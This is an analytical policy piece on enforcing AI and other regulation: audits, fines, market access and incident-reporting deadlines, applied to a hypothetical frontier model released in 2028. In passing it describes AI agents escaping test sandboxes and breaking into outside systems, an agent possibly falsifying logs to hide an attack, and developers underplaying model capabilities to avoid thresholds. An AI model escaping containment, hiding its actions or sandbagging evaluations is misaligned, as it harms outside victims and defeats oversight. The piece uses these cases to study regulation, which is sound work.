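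Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year to check for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often different groups pass. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not set a minimum.

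In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each (*Null Compliance*, 2024). After checking the students' findings and contacting the companies, the researchers had found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

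The audits that employers did publish looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

That decision can make financial sense. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more, and a bad audit would be useful evidence for the people suing. AI developers may face a similar choice about whether to publish an alarming test result.

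A longer search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found 116 audits by November 2024. It found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimated that more than 98% used software to manage job applications, which often includes automated screening. Many of the audits lacked data on candidates' race or sex. The city did not collect the audits centrally, and some companies or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

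The city agency responsible for the law did little to find breaches itself. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller covering July 2023 to June 2025. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency identified one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

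None of this evidence shows whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, because no study compared similar employers with and without the law. It does show that complaints are a poor way to detect some breaches, because a rejected candidate usually doesn't know how much a program's score counted. Hugging Face similarly could not tell at first whose agent had attacked it.

It also helps if the authority knows which companies the law covers, as it should under the EU's notification duty and New York State's registration scheme. California has no such register, so when a company hasn't published a safety framework, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, as with missing audits in New York City.

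Even an honest audit can measure the wrong thing. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired. According to the researchers, an audit limited to these overall figures, like those under Local Law 144, would have found no discrimination. When they followed candidates through each stage, they found five disparities, including impact ratios below 0.8 in shortlisting for mid-salary and full-time jobs. The Illinois audits could similarly miss a danger that the developer's own tests do not cover.

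### Risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives companies much less room to decide that its strictest duties do not apply to them. The European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population visit each month, and it publishes the list. It added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). Companies can challenge a designation. Amazon and Zalando both did, lost in the EU's General Court, and have appealed. Amazon won a temporary delay of its duty to publish information about advertisers, but a higher court overturned the delay.

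The Digital Services Act requires designated companies to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, reduce those risks and undergo an independent audit. These duties make it the closest precedent for the AI Act's rules for frontier models. The Commission enforces both, and both rely heavily on companies to assess themselves. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for frontier models under the AI Act. A ban on a platform is possible only in extreme cases and involves a court.

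The duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but the Commission did not issue its first fine until December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. Larger fines followed, including one of €550 million on 20 July 2026 against AliExpress for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. Stan (2026) reported in *AliExpress fine* that this was the largest fine under the act up to that point. The Commission had already penalised Temu, another Chinese shopping platform, according to Chávarri (2026) in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*.

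It is too early to tell whether these fines have made the platforms safer. Even if illegal sales fall, other changes, such as customs checks or new business models, could be part of the reason.

A case against Meta gives a better idea of what self-assessment can miss. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission takes the preliminary view that Meta did not properly assess the likelihood or severity of harm from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and did too little to prevent it. It says Meta lacked effective measures against fake accounts that posted large numbers of these advertisements. Yet the risk had been visible for years and had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

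The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it. If the Commission is right, a company can report the same risk every year without resolving it, and an annual report does little unless someone checks what the company did about the risks in the previous one. The EU's AI Office could compare each new model report with the last and ask the developer about risks that have not changed.

The independent audits also have a weakness, because the platform pays for them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the Digital Services Act tries to protect independence by checking auditors for conflicts of interest. But auditors can subcontract specialised work, such as examining how an algorithm functions, and research on financial auditing shows that lead auditors find it hard to supervise such work even when they know the subject. The same problem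 could easily arise in AI if a large accounting firm wins the contract and hires a small testing laboratory that also depends on developers for business.

Slow enforcement is likely to be a bigger problem for AI. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding. The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its enforcement powers, but if a full case takes as long as Meta's, the developer may have replaced the model several times before the decision. A fine could still deter future breaches, but preventing harm from the model under investigation would require restricting it before the decision.

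### Clinical trials and fines that never came

American law imposes another reporting duty with potentially heavy penalties, but the government has hardly enforced it. Under a 2007 law, the organisers of many trials of drugs and medical devices must post the results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the trial's main completion date. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine organisers that do not comply. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* gives the maximum fine as $14,724 per study per day, or more than $5 million over a year.

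Missing results are relatively easy to detect, because anyone can look up registered trials and their dates on ClinicalTrials.gov. Compliance has still been poor. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* cites a study by DeVito and colleagues of 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Only 1,722 (41%) had done so on time.

An FDA analysis in 2026 found that 29.6% of eligible studies had submitted no results, according to Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). The FDA's figure does not count late results as missing, so it does not necessarily mean that compliance has improved since 2019.

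The FDA has mostly enforced the duty to report clinical trial results by sending warnings. The law firm McDermott counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013, of which only eight led to a formal notice and none to a fine (*FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*). On 30 March 2026 the agency contacted more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials, but Wicks and Clissold (2026) point out in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* that it was still seeking "voluntary compliance". An FDA spokesperson told RAPS that fines and further notices could follow (*FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*).

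So few of the preliminary notices led to a formal notice that many recipients probably posted their results. The notices may have prompted them to do so, but some might have posted anyway, and the FDA could also have dropped some cases. The agency could test whether the notices work by sending its next ones to a random half of the organisers with overdue results and comparing the two groups after six months. Even if every notice worked, 232 in about 13 years could not have much effect on a problem involving thousands of trials.

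The expected fine therefore depends on the chance that the authority detects a breach and then imposes the penalty. A $5 million fine will not deter companies that have good reason to think nobody will ever pay it. Companies will likewise find the AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover more credible once the Commission has fined someone. A smaller fine that an authority imposes quickly and regularly might deter more breaches than a very large one that it considers too drastic to use.

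Publicly funded trials did worse than those funded by companies. In 2022 the inspector general responsible for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, found that NIH had not ensured compliance in the trials it ran or funded. NIH has since sent more than 300 letters about possible breaches. Companies may have done better because they have larger compliance departments, but unlike most academic researchers, they also need the FDA's permission to sell a product.

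### What approval before sale adds

Drug companies behave differently when their product's approval is at stake. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of approved neuropsychiatric drugs before and after the 2007 law applied. Only 10 of the 101 earlier trials had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, while all 41 later trials did, 32 of them within 30 days of the drug's approval.

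Companies also became more open about disappointing results. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 were missing from the medical literature and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation. All six later ones were published, one of them with a misleading interpretation.

One plausible reason is that a company applying for approval has to certify that it has complied with the reporting duty, as McDermott notes. A company that has not complied risks trouble with an application that may be worth billions of dollars. The same statute governs trials in general, but only 41% of those report on time.

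This evidence is only suggestive, because the study compares two periods and attitudes to publishing trial results were changing anyway. It also covers only approved drugs in one area of medicine, so it omits companies that abandoned a drug and had less reason to report. Still, it suggests that an authority can get much better reporting without heavy fines if it makes reporting a condition of something companies want.

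The best-known argument for requiring drug approval comes from the case of thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries around 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it for the FDA, repeatedly asked the company for more evidence of its safety. While the company was still waiting for approval, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thousands of children in other countries were born with these defects, but the United States had only a few cases, mostly from unapproved samples that doctors had received.

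Thalidomide shows that a regulator with the power to delay approval can prevent a disaster, but not that requiring approval does more good than harm overall. The same caution keeps useful drugs from patients, and the resulting deaths attract much less attention than a scandal over a dangerous drug. Regulators therefore have a stronger incentive to avoid approving bad drugs than to avoid delaying good ones. Some of the delay is due to limited resources. Since 1992 the FDA has used fees from companies to hire more reviewers, and reviews have become considerably faster.

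If a six-month review delays a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year, the delay leads to 500 deaths. The review is still worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of stopping a drug that would kill 10,000 people. Delaying a frontier model by a few months would usually just inconvenience users and reduce the developer's revenue, though it could also lead to deaths if the model would have improved medical care or helped hospitals defend against cyberattacks. A disaster caused by a frontier model could be much larger than thalidomide, but nobody can estimate its probability well.

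The comparison also depends on how good the tests are. Drug reviewers can rely on trials that compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not. Tests of frontier models are less conclusive, so a reviewer would probably make more mistakes. Unlike a drug awaiting approval, an unreleased model can also leave the laboratory on its own, as OpenAI's did.

### How the four factors work together

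The older regimes combine the four factors in different ways, as the table shows.

| Regime | Chance of detection | Penalty | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Power over market access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old system | Low, because audits were unreliable | Closure or loss of utilities, used regularly | The factory does both | Board can close a factory |
| Gujarat, new system | Higher, with repeat readings | Same | Researchers assign, a central fund pays | Same |
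| New York City hiring law | Low, because it depends on complaints | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | The employer does both | No approval before use |
| EU Digital Services Act | Moderate, but investigations take years | Up to 6% of turnover, used since 2025 | The platform does both | Ban only in extreme cases |
| US clinical trial reporting | High for registered trials | Up to $14,724 per study per day, never used | No audit required | None for most academic trials |
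| US drug approval | High, because the FDA reviews the evidence | Lost sales, as well as legal penalties | The FDA reviews applications itself, partly funded by company fees | FDA can refuse approval |

Only the two Gujarat rows allow a fair comparison, because they describe similar factories in the same place at the same time. They provide causal evidence for combining independent assignment and payment of auditors with checks on their work. The other rows differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

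The evidence on the size of penalties is the weakest, since none of these studies compared larger and smaller fines with everything else held the same. The clinical trial figures show that a high maximum fine is not enough, but the maximum may still matter. A fine as small as South Korea's would give a large AI developer little reason to comply even if the government imposed it every time.

Strength in one factor cannot make up for a complete failure in another. Gujarat's board had severe penalties and was willing to use them, but it lacked reliable information about which factories deserved them, so doubling the fine would not solve its problem. The FDA had the information about missing trial results but did not impose the penalties, a problem that better auditors would not solve. A government that wants to improve a frontier AI law should therefore start by finding out whether it lacks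 reliable information or penalties that are actually imposed.

Market access may be the hardest factor to replace, because the company has to show the authority that it has complied, so enforcement does not depend on someone discovering a breach. But no experiment comparable to Gujarat's has tested this, and the authority still needs enough expertise to recognise a weak application.

### Whether AI changes too fast for the comparison

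Factories and medicines change slowly, while developers replace frontier models every few months. A test that works this year may be useless next year, so lessons from pollution control might not apply. This is a good reason not to copy the details of the older laws. An annual audit, for example, could assess several models that the developer has already replaced. It would make more sense to require an audit when a developer releases a much more capable model or starts using one internally.

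The objection is much weaker when applied to incentives. An auditor who wants a developer's business next year has a reason to be lenient, however often the developer releases models. Under Local Law 144, which concerns AI software, employers decided that the law did not cover them, complaints went to the wrong office, and officials overlooked problems in documents they had already collected. These were the law's main problems, and they had little to do with the speed of technical change.

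Rapid change also makes some of the older failures more serious. Four years of risk assessments that leave a problem largely unchanged are already a serious failure on a social network, and in AI the same delay would span many generations of models. This strengthens the case for giving officials information before a model is released and powers they can use within days.

The difference in the type of harm matters more than the difference in the speed of change. Factories pollute every day, so researchers could measure whether a reform reduced pollution. The worst AI harms may happen rarely or never, so researchers could not compare two laws by counting catastrophes. They would have to measure intermediate results, such as whether a second evaluator can reproduce a developer's scores, whether developers fix the weaknesses that testers find, and how quickly they report incidents.

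Governments could begin collecting that evidence now. For example, the EU or Illinois could choose outside evaluators by lottery for some models, let developers choose them for others, and have a separate team repeat a sample of the tests in both groups. There are too few frontier developers for an experiment as large as Gujarat's, and results from the same developer would not be fully independent. But each major release involves many tests, so even a small trial could show whether evaluators chosen by developers tend to report safer results.

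## One model and one incident under every regime

Suppose an American company with $50 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens, the training takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every compute threshold now in law. Staff start using the model on 1 February 2028, and the company releases it worldwide on 3 April as a chatbot and through an API. Every duty enacted by early December 2026 in the jurisdictions compared here will have taken effect by then, unless legislators change the laws first. The example also assumes that the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, that South Korea has ended its grace period for fines, and that Japan has passed a bill matching its November 2026 outline.

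### From training to release

The EU would learn about the model first. If the company estimates the training compute on 1 October 2027, just before the main run, it must notify the European Commission by 15 October. Unless it already has a safety framework, it must finalise one by 12 November and send it to the AI Office within five business days. The three US states require a published framework, and New York and Illinois also require the company to register, but none of the three requires notice of a particular training run.

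During the two months of internal use, the company has to finish the EU's full risk assessment, normally with outside evaluators. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. February and March 2028 have 44, so the company has time to test the model, fix the worst weaknesses and test it again. Giving outside testers access does not yet require a transparency report in California, because the law's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

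The company must send each of the three states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If it uses a model internally for only two months before release, that whole period can fall between two summaries. If the last summary went out on 31 January, the next is due on 30 April, almost four weeks after the release.

By 3 April the company must give the AI Office its model report, or an interim version followed by the rest within 15 business days. It must also publish a transparency report for the three states. It sends South Korea's ministry the results of its own risk assessment. In Japan the company would need safeguards in place, but the outline does not specify a start date. China requires a completed filing before the service opens to the public there, so the company could launch worldwide on a single day only if Chinese officials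 were satisfied in time. Britain's AI Security Institute would see the model early only if the company offered it.

The EU expects an updated model report by early October, unless one of the Code's exceptions applies. Illinois requires an independent audit every year, and the company must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

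### The clocks after a break-in

Now suppose that on 8 February an agent running on the model escapes from a closed hacking test. It breaks into a software company with customers in Germany, Japan and the United States and copies confidential files. The break-in injures nobody, and repairs cost $5 million. The developer's staff discover it at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 1 March.

Under the EU Code, the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days, by 6 March. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. The company might argue that the AI Act does not cover a model it has not yet released, and the Code cannot extend the Act, but a company that signed the Code would find it awkward not to report. If the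 company resolves the incident on 15 March, its final report is due by 14 May.

New York and Illinois would require a report by 9 a.m. on 4 March and California by 16 March, but only if the break-in is a "critical safety incident". Judging by how California officials treated the Hugging Face break-in, this one probably is not, though it could be if the agent had also falsified its activity logs to hide the attack. If a qualifying incident also put hospital patients in imminent danger, California and Illinois would require a warning to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

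Japan's planned law would require a report on serious harm, but the published accounts give no deadline and leave it unclear whether a provider would have to report on a model that nobody in Japan uses yet. China's filing rules apply to services offered to the public, so they do not apply to this case. South Korea's Article 32 requires a system for responding to incidents but sets no deadline in days, and Britain has no frontier AI law. General laws on cybersecurity and personal data could still require the victim as well as the developer to report in several of these places.

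All the fixed deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or has reason to believe it has happened. In the example, staff took 22 days to notice the break-in, which is longer than California's reporting period. If California adopted New York's deadline, the report would be due 12 days earlier. Better monitoring of agents could save more time than that. The EU Code at least requires developers to look for incidents.

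### The duties side by side

The table applies to this company and this model, under the law and plans as of early December 2026. Only the Japanese row describes a proposal.

| Regime | Trigger | Test required | Outside tester | Recipient | Periodic report | Deadline for a cyber incident | Maximum penalty and share of revenue | Power to stop release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
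| Japan (proposed) | Capable service with enough users in Japan; no figures yet | None announced; safeguards required | None announced | National government | None announced | Not announced | ¥100 million, about $628,000 (0.0013%), unconfirmed | None announced; officials can order better safeguards |
| EU | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Full assessment before release | Yes under the Code, with exceptions | AI Office | Every six months for the most capable models, under the Code | 5 days, under the Code | $1.5 billion (3%) | No approval needed; Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
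| California | More than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Whatever the company's framework promises | Not required | Public and Office of Emergency Services | Internal-use summary every three months | 15 days, if the incident qualifies | $1 million per violation (0.002%) | None |
| New York | Same as California | Same as California | Not required | Public and Department of Financial Services | Same as California; registration every two years | 72 hours, if the incident qualifies | $1 million (0.002%), then $3 million (0.006%) | None for unsafe models; registration required |
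| Illinois | Same as California | Same as California | Yearly auditor, who need not test the model | Public, emergency management agency and attorney general | Same as California; yearly audit | 72 hours, if the incident qualifies | $1 million (0.002%), then $3 million (0.006%) | None |
| China | Service that could influence the public; no compute threshold | Mostly tests for prohibited content | Officials test the service | Central and provincial cyberspace authorities | New assessment after an important update | None in the filing rules | Loss of the service in China | Officials can withhold the filing |
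| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment, with no set tests | Not required | Ministry of Science and ICT | Results of risk work | None in Article 32 | 30 million won, about $20,300 (0.00004%) | No approval needed; ministry can order corrections |
| Britain | None | None | AI Security Institute, by agreement | The institute, by agreement | None | None | None | None |

The company earns about $95,000 a minute. It would earn enough to pay the EU's maximum fine in 11 days, California's in about ten and a half minutes and South Korea's in 13 seconds. California would have to prove 1,500 violations to reach the EU's figure. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July 2026, a year-long breach could cost the company $365 million, or 0.7% of revenue.

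Comparing a fine with revenue is crude, because the company will weigh the fine against what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the new model would add $5 billion a year, or about $96 million a week, and skipping an evaluation would let the company launch four weeks earlier, for a gain of about $385 million. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh that gain only if the company saw more than about a one in four chance of having to pay it. A $1 million fine would not outweigh the gain even if it were certain. Lawsuits and lost customers might, but they do not depend on the size of the fine.

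China's sanction is the loss of the service there, so its cost depends on the company's Chinese revenue. A company with no Chinese customers would lose nothing. If the company in this example made 2% of its revenue in China, it would lose $1 billion a year, which would exceed California's maximum fine in less than nine hours.

### Compute or capability

If the company had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the frontier duties in the three states and South Korea would no longer apply, but the EU's would. A model trained with that much compute could still be dangerous, and developers are likely to need less compute over time to build equally capable models. If the compute needed halved every year, developers could match the example's model with less than 10^26 FLOP after about 19 months, and with less than 10^25 after nearly five years. The EU's lower threshold would therefore keep covering models of that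 ability for longer, but it would also cover many models that are no longer near the frontier.

Computation at the time of use is a separate problem. Running a model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token, or 2 × 10^12 for this one. An agent that works through 10 million tokens on a hard task uses 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Running it 1,000 times and keeping the best attempt uses 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the training compute. A model just under a legal threshold could therefore become much better at finding software flaws while moving hardly any closer to the threshold, even if the law counted these operations.

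The EU Code addresses part of this. It directs developers to consider the computing power available when a model runs, and lists an increase in that power as a possible reason to update the model report (Samwald et al.). But the Code applies only to models that already count as having systemic risk under the Act.

A capability threshold would track the danger more closely, but it requires someone to measure the capability. OpenAI's Astra scored above or below the threshold on one biology test depending on how the company counted refusals. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could choose the lower figure or make little effort to bring out what its model can do.

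SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to change the law's thresholds. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. A compute threshold is simple and developers can predict whether they will meet it, but it is hard for outsiders to check because developers seldom publish the figure. A capability threshold is hard to predict but easier for outsiders to check, since anyone with access can test a released model. Revenue is fairly easy to check but indicates little about danger.

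The two measures work best in sequence, with compute determining who has to test and the results determining the developer's other duties. Officials then need a way to add dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, though this power is of little use unless the state employs people who can find such models. The Commission can already add them by designation, and South Korea may follow. *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Output Labels* (An, 2026) describes a bill from August that would let the state designate and manage models posing a serious risk to national security or public safety. The bill was still at an early stage, and was one of nine amendments to the AI Basic Act that members of the National Assembly had introduced in about six weeks.

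### Two months inside the company

In February and March the model can already do damage, and few officials know much about it. The EU covers this period most fully. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include the developer's own use, so a signatory may keep using a model internally only if it finds the risks acceptable. The model report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. This could give the AI Office some warning of a successor, but the office receives the report only around the release. California requires a company's framework to explain how the company reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but lets the company decide what counts as extensive.

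Google opposed pre-release duties in Japan, and there are reasons to agree. A model in development changes constantly, so it is not obvious when to assess it, and a report on unreleased work would be valuable to competitors and spies. Making researchers wait for permission before each internal trial would also slow safety research.

These objections are strong against requiring approval for every internal version but weak against requiring reports of break-ins, because a break-in is a definite event with an outside victim. Internal models may also run with fewer safeguards and have access to the company's own code and computers, and the worst known escapes of 2026 happened during internal tests. A law could require a short notice when a model goes into wide use inside the company, and a report within 72 hours of discovering that a model has attacked an outside system. In the example, the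 company would send the notice around 1 February and the report by 4 March. The law would have to define "wide use" with a number, perhaps of staff or of agents running at once, and any number would be somewhat arbitrary.

Another South Korean bill that An describes addresses the cause of such incidents. It would require businesses to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Unlike a reporting deadline, these duties might have prevented the break-in, though the agent in the example escaped from a test that was supposed to be closed.

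### Open weights and foreign developers

If the company publishes the model's weights on 3 April instead of running a service, the EU's duties still apply. California's do too, because SB 53 counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. Japan's plan and China's filing rules both focus on services, so the company might have no duties in either country.

The rules also do not cover what happens when a stranger then downloads the model and retrains it to answer questions about weapons. Under the EU's guidelines, the stranger becomes responsible as a developer only by using more than a third of the original training compute, which here means 10^26 FLOP. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The original company's assessment before release is therefore the last point at which these laws are likely to help, and it should cover a version of the model retrained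 for harm.

Open weights also have advantages. Researchers can study the model without the developer's permission, and smaller companies can build on it without depending on a supplier. If an equally capable model is already available for download, delaying a second one prevents little harm. A rule could therefore factor in how much a release adds to what people can already get. The original assessment should still apply to every model above the threshold, open-weight or not.

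If the company were based in a country where none of these governments could collect a fine, the penalties in the table would matter less than control over access to the market. The EU could restrict the chatbot and China could keep it offline. California would have to win a case in court and then find assets to seize. Japan has not announced any way to make such a company pay.

### One evaluation and one report

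If all eight authorities each ran a 20-business-day evaluation in turn, the testing would take 160 business days, or nearly eight months. Running the evaluations in parallel would be quicker but would need eight teams of specialists, who are already scarce. Much of the work would be duplicated, because tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control are relevant to the EU Code, the state frameworks and Japan's plan. China's content tests would remain separate, and the EU would still want an assessment of harmful manipulation.

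Anthropic's proposal in Japan for a single evaluation and a single report would avoid that duplication. Japan's ruling party, however, has wanted the country to do more testing itself. The LDP's *Urgent Proposal on Strengthening the AI Safety Institute* (2025) set a goal of having developers worldwide commission the Japanese institute to evaluate frontier models before release. The institute would work with other organisations at first and later do the evaluations itself. Other governments might accept its results, or Japan might become one more place where developers have to send their models.

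California's SB 53 offers a limited precedent by letting the state accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own incident reporting, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A company that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law. The clause does not cover foreign rules, and it does not apply to SB 53's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports.

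Incident reports would be the easiest place to start. The European Commission published a template for them in November 2025, according to MLex (2025). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same few items for Illinois that California requires. The company could write one account of the break-in by 4 March and add a page of legal reasons for each authority. The differing definitions of an incident are a bigger obstacle than the forms, because the company might have to tell the EU about an incident that it could lawfully withhold from California.

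Sharing evaluations is riskier, since every country would inherit the same mistakes. If one evaluation has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, two independent ones would both miss it only 4% of the time. Evaluators often use similar methods, so in practice a second evaluation helps less than that, but it still helps. Companies might also take their models to whichever recognised evaluator was most lenient. A country that relied on a foreign evaluation could lose access to it for political reasons, as Britain found in September 2026 when the White House asked developers to hold back new models.

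Governments could avoid most of these problems by accepting the same documents and reaching their own conclusions. The company would write one full report, similar to the EU's model report, and each authority could ask questions about it and repeat the tests it cared about most. How many countries could take part would depend on confidentiality. California already exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, and could do the same for a fuller report. China would be much harder to include, because an American developer would be reluctant to give the Chinese government an unredacted account of how its model breaks into computer systems, and the US government might not allow it.
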